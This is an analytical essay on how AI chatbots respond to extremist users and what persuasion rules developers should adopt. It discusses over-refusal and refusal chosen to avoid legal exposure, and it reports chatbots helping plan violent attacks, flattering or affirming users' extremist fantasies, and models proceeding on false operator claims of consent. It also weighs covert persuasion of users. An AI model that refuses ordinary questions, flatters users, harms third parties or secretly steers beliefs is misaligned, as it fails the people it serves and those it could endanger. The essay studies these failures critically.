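The model should change its position when it meets new evidence, because some users will be right, but hold it when the user only repeats a claim. Developers could test this by running the same conversation twice, once with a good new argument in the fifth message and once with the old claim repeated more forcefully.

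A model can apparently sympathize with someone about losing a job without agreeing that immigrants planned it. ChatGPT acknowledged the user's feelings in 43 per cent of its replies and produced no high-risk ones. Nomi acknowledged them in only 16 per cent and produced more high-risk replies than any other chatbot except Arya.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document on how their models should behave and a shorter usage policy for customers. Both companies revise these texts often, so the date of each version matters.

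OpenAI has changed its guidance on persuasion. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, it told the model to "inform, not influence". In one example, a user says that the earth is flat, and the approved reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade them. DebunkBot, by contrast, tried to change users' beliefs. OpenAI dropped the "inform, not influence" rule in February 2025. The December 2025 version forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and counts selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial subjects as steering. It also tells the model not to flatter users.

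Under the same version, the model should by default describe the main positions on a contested political question fairly. It may write general political persuasion on request, but it may not manipulate the political views of a particular person or group. That ban may conflict with a debunking dialogue about election fraud, which works by answering one person's own reasons. OpenAI would presumably say that accurate answers aren't manipulation, but the model still has to distinguish between the two.

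The Model Spec's guidance on violence is more specific, and is close to what a youth worker might do. If a user asks the model to agree with a violent extremist ideology, the model should consider what may be behind the request, explain the harm, and point to lawful ways to pursue the grievance. If someone seems about to hurt another person, it should urge safety without threatening to report them.

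Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should normally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, but state well-established facts plainly even when they are unwelcome. An operator can restrict what Claude talks about or give it a persona, but may not make it work against the users it is talking to.

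Those honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. A requested persuasive essay does not count as a lie, because both Claude and the requester know that it isn't a sincere assertion. That may help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 argued for most conspiracy theories when Kowal and colleagues asked it to. This reasoning works for a debating exercise, but fails when the reader didn't request the argument.

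The usage policies mostly list prohibitions. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans use for terrorism, violence, deceit and political campaigning. It also requires human review of high-stakes decisions in areas such as law enforcement and national security, so a customer could not let a chatbot like Aldous decide by itself which former militants were still dangerous. Anthropic's September 2025 policy bans the promotion of violent extremism and requires companies to disclose that their public chatbots are AI. Neither company tells its models to look for dangerous beliefs and change them. Their rules most closely match a model that disagrees openly when the user raises the subject.

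### Refusing, answering and disagreeing

A model that refuses to discuss extremism cannot argue badly, invent evidence, or gradually come to agree with the user. Its developer also avoids accusations of propaganda. Refusal is plainly right when a user asks for help with violence, but many chatbots still don't refuse. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. Eight of ten popular chatbots would help plan an attack. Claude and Snapchat's My AI usually refused, but only Claude also reliably tried to discourage the attack.

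Refusal is harder to justify as a response to opinions. It shuts out teachers and frightened parents as well as extremists, and it leaves the extremists' beliefs unchanged. It can also be absurd. Replika, for example, thanked an analyst for a pair of jeans after the analyst wrote that Jews who were silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes.

In ISD's scoring, where lower is better, refusals averaged 1.6 and changes of subject 1.9, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for replies that challenged the user. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only replies that discouraged harm or rejected the harmful idea could get the best score, so a refusal was almost bound to do worse. Dukić and colleagues also report that after a mainstream model refused to continue, it agreed uncritically in its next reply 38 per cent of the time. But they recorded only 34 such refusals, and their figures for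 how often one kind of reply followed another imply about 400 uncritical replies in total, whereas they counted 320.

Giving accurate answers is the least controversial role. The user chooses the subject and gets what he asked for, and nobody has given the model the job of improving him. This role may also be nearly as effective as deliberate persuasion, since participants in *Just the Facts* changed their beliefs about as much when the prompt asked only for accurate information. Those participants, however, had named their conspiracy theory and given their evidence for it. Someone who already believes that Jews control the press may never ask whether it is true. He may instead ask which newspaper owners are Jewish, and if the model answers only that question, a correct list of names would strengthen his false belief.

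Assistants can also give false balance, offering several points of view without rejecting the harmful one. In the ISD tests, mainstream chatbots did this in 21 per cent of replies about misogyny but only 7 per cent of those about antisemitism. Outside scrutiny may partly explain the difference. The American campaign group ADL, for example, has run more than 25,000 test exchanges on antisemitism and extremism. Alternatively, the prompts about women may have mixed more matters of opinion with the hatred.

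An assistant can openly disagree with the man who asks for a list of Jewish newspaper owners. It can reply that some owners are Jewish and most are not, and that shared ancestry is no evidence of a plot. Because the disagreement is open, he can see what the assistant is doing and argue back. In a private conversation, he could easily take a helpful reply that ignores the accusation as agreement. If he has said that he wants to hurt somebody, the case for speaking up is much stronger, because the possible victim also has an interest in the conversation.

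The best objection to general assistants taking on this role is that the user didn't ask for a debate. People say ugly things to a chatbot when they are drunk, grieving or joking, and a lecture may teach them to say such things somewhere else. The model may also misunderstand them, and it cannot see their faces. If it made such corrections millions of times, one company would have great influence over what people think is reasonable. Most of these worries are about how much the model argues. It could say once that it disagrees, briefly give its main reason, and let the user decide whether to continue. If the user makes a threat, the model should be more persistent and offer the number of someone who can help.

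### Working for an operator

A service that openly offers debunking has advantages over an ordinary assistant because its users have agreed to the conversation, experts can choose the material, and a counsellor can take over. It is also the role closest to the experiments on conspiracy theories. The objection is that its operator may target the wrong beliefs, collect confessions, or label its critics extremists.

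The only serious argument for covert persuasion is that it could reach people who would never accept an invitation. The downside is especially large for a general assistant, because people also rely on it for things like medical questions and letters to their landlord. If it secretly tried to change the politics of a few thousand suspected extremists, every other user would have reason to wonder whether they were targets too. Velez and colleagues tried hidden persuasion in an everyday assistant, and it barely worked.

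Even an operator that sounds honest poses a problem, because the model cannot check who its operator is. An operator might write in the system prompt that a charity runs the service and that the users are young people leaving violent groups. A security ministry that counts a banned trade union as a violent group could write the same prompt. The Zurich researchers falsely told their models that Reddit users had consented, and the models continued with the task.

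The model can judge the instructions more easily than the story behind them, by considering what harm they could do if the stated purpose were false. The ministry could do little damage with an instruction to say openly that the service opposes attacks on civilians and to concede when the user is right. It could do a great deal of damage with an instruction to hide the aim, find out who else attends the meetings, or argue that the union is criminal. Anthropic's constitution similarly gives operators the benefit of the doubt on unusual instructions, but less of it as the potential harm grows.

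This won't catch everything, because the ministry could write impeccable instructions and still read the transcripts afterwards. Only the developer can deal with that, by checking the organisation's identity, restricting access to the data by contract, and cutting off customers who break the contract. A small charity would find such checks tedious, but any serious funder would ask it similar questions.

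### Who judges which persuasion is good

Letting AI persuade for good purposes but not for bad ones, which is many people's first thought, requires someone to decide which purposes are good. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt observe in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that people across the political spectrum worry about AI's influence but disagree sharply about what is wrong with it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes this disagreement in the United States, where conservatives complain that the main chatbots are biased against them and liberals distrust technology executives' closeness to those in power. If a company announced a list of beliefs for its model to correct, it would confirm some people's suspicions whatever the list contained.

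In *DeliberationBench*, the same three researchers (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) try to get round this problem with a standard for good influence that people with different politics could accept as legitimate. Their benchmark is modelled on deliberative polls, in which a cross-section of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue in small groups, and researchers record how opinions change. If an AI moves people in the same direction as the poll did, that is some reason to think its influence resembles that of informed discussion, while movement in the opposite direction may be a sign that something is wrong.

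This is better than letting a company decide, because the direction comes from citizens who have thought about the matter. It works better for public policy than for extremism. Nobody has polled citizens on most of the accusations that users bring to a chatbot, and a fair discussion can still reach a false conclusion if the evidence is secret, as it was with the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King. Matching the direction also doesn't make the method acceptable, since an AI could lead people to the citizens' conclusion by frightening them.

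Elevate's judges were specialists with a rubric, time to read, and a narrow subject, and they still disagreed about where harm began. A general assistant would have to make that judgment constantly, on every subject, with no panel to consult.

### When the user goes elsewhere

If an assistant refuses a user's question, other chatbots will answer it. Gab put its chatbot Arya into Apple's and Google's app stores in February 2026, so someone whom ChatGPT has turned away could be talking to Arya a few minutes later. A developer may still regard refusal as the safe choice because nothing the model wrote can then appear in court.

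In the ISD tests, mainstream chatbots gave high-risk replies 3.3 per cent of the time, and Arya did so 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a mainstream assistant refused everyone who raised these subjects, and 4 per cent of them moved to Arya and had equally long conversations there. That 4 per cent would receive slightly more high-risk replies in total than the whole group would have received if the assistant had answered everyone and failed at the usual rate. Nobody knows whether the real share is 4 per cent, or 0.4, or 20. People who would switch to Arya may also be the ones who would have ignored a good answer, in which case refusing them loses less.

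An agreeable AI companion can be dangerous without sharing the user's ideology. In 2021 a man went to Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II after long conversations with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika. Dukić and colleagues point out that the chatbot did not openly advocate terrorism but affirmed his fantasy, with nobody else there to question it. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation made the general point that a private conversation with an AI has fewer checks and balances than a social media platform. On a forum, a stranger might have challenged the man's fantasy.

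The risk of losing users justifies explaining a refusal, limiting it to the dangerous request, and staying available for the rest of the conversation. It doesn't justify agreeing with users to keep them, because an assistant that flattered an extremist to make him stay would be doing the harm itself. It also doesn't justify hiding the disagreement, since he may well notice.

### Accuracy and openness, or direction

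Developers could write a rule about how a model may persuade, requiring accurate claims, fair context and a declared aim, whatever the conclusion. They could instead allow persuasion away from extremism and forbid persuasion towards it, though in easy cases both rules would lead to the same decision.

| Request | Accuracy and openness | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks whether the "great replacement" is real | Explain why it is false | Explain why it is false |
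| A user describes a real plot, such as MK Ultra | Agree, and correct any errors | Argue against it, if the rule targets conspiracy theories |
| A charity wants an open argument against attacks on civilians | Allow | Allow |
| A charity wants the same argument made secretly | Refuse | Allow |
| A recruiter wants an open, accurate case for revenge killings | Allow, unless another rule forbids it | Refuse |

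The rule about accuracy and openness handles the model's errors better than a rule about direction. If the model is wrong about a theory, the user knows the model is arguing and can produce evidence, which it has to take seriously. Under a rule about direction, a mistaken belief about what is extreme directly shapes the model's behaviour, and the user's objections look like signs of extremism. Outsiders can also check accuracy and disclosure from transcripts and system prompts without first agreeing on politics. Dukić and colleagues want the British government to make companies disclose what their chatbots are meant to achieve, which would make these checks easier.

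But requiring accuracy and openness is not enough, because an extremist recruiter could meet both requirements. The sensible remedy is one narrow rule that forbids the model to argue for attacks on people, without asking it to change users' beliefs. To obey the rule, the model has to recognise a call for violence, which is much easier than deciding which of a billion users hold beliefs that need correcting. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories suggests that developers can train such a prohibition into a model.

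Prohibiting a model from promoting killing is still taking sides. Such a model would have declined to write leaflets for the armed wing of the African National Congress if they called for attacks on people. But people in a just rebellion can write their own leaflets, whereas a model that promoted killing on request would help every unjust rebellion too. People can still ask the model about the history and ethics of armed resistance and get a straight answer.

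Declaring the aim may also remove up to half of the effect, based on the evidence so far, and some people will close the window as soon as they read the notice. A developer who adopts the rule has to accept that some of those people might have changed their minds if the model had not stated its purpose.

Developers can test whether a model follows such a rule by telling it to argue openly against a false rumour popular on the left, then against an equally false one popular on the right. They could compare the accuracy of its claims, the context it leaves out, and how soon it gives way. Adding true accusations that sound like conspiracy theories would show whether it concedes that they are true. Developers could also include harmless users, whom the ISD tests left out, such as a student writing about the Islamic State who should get help with her footnotes without having to prove that she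 is not a terrorist.
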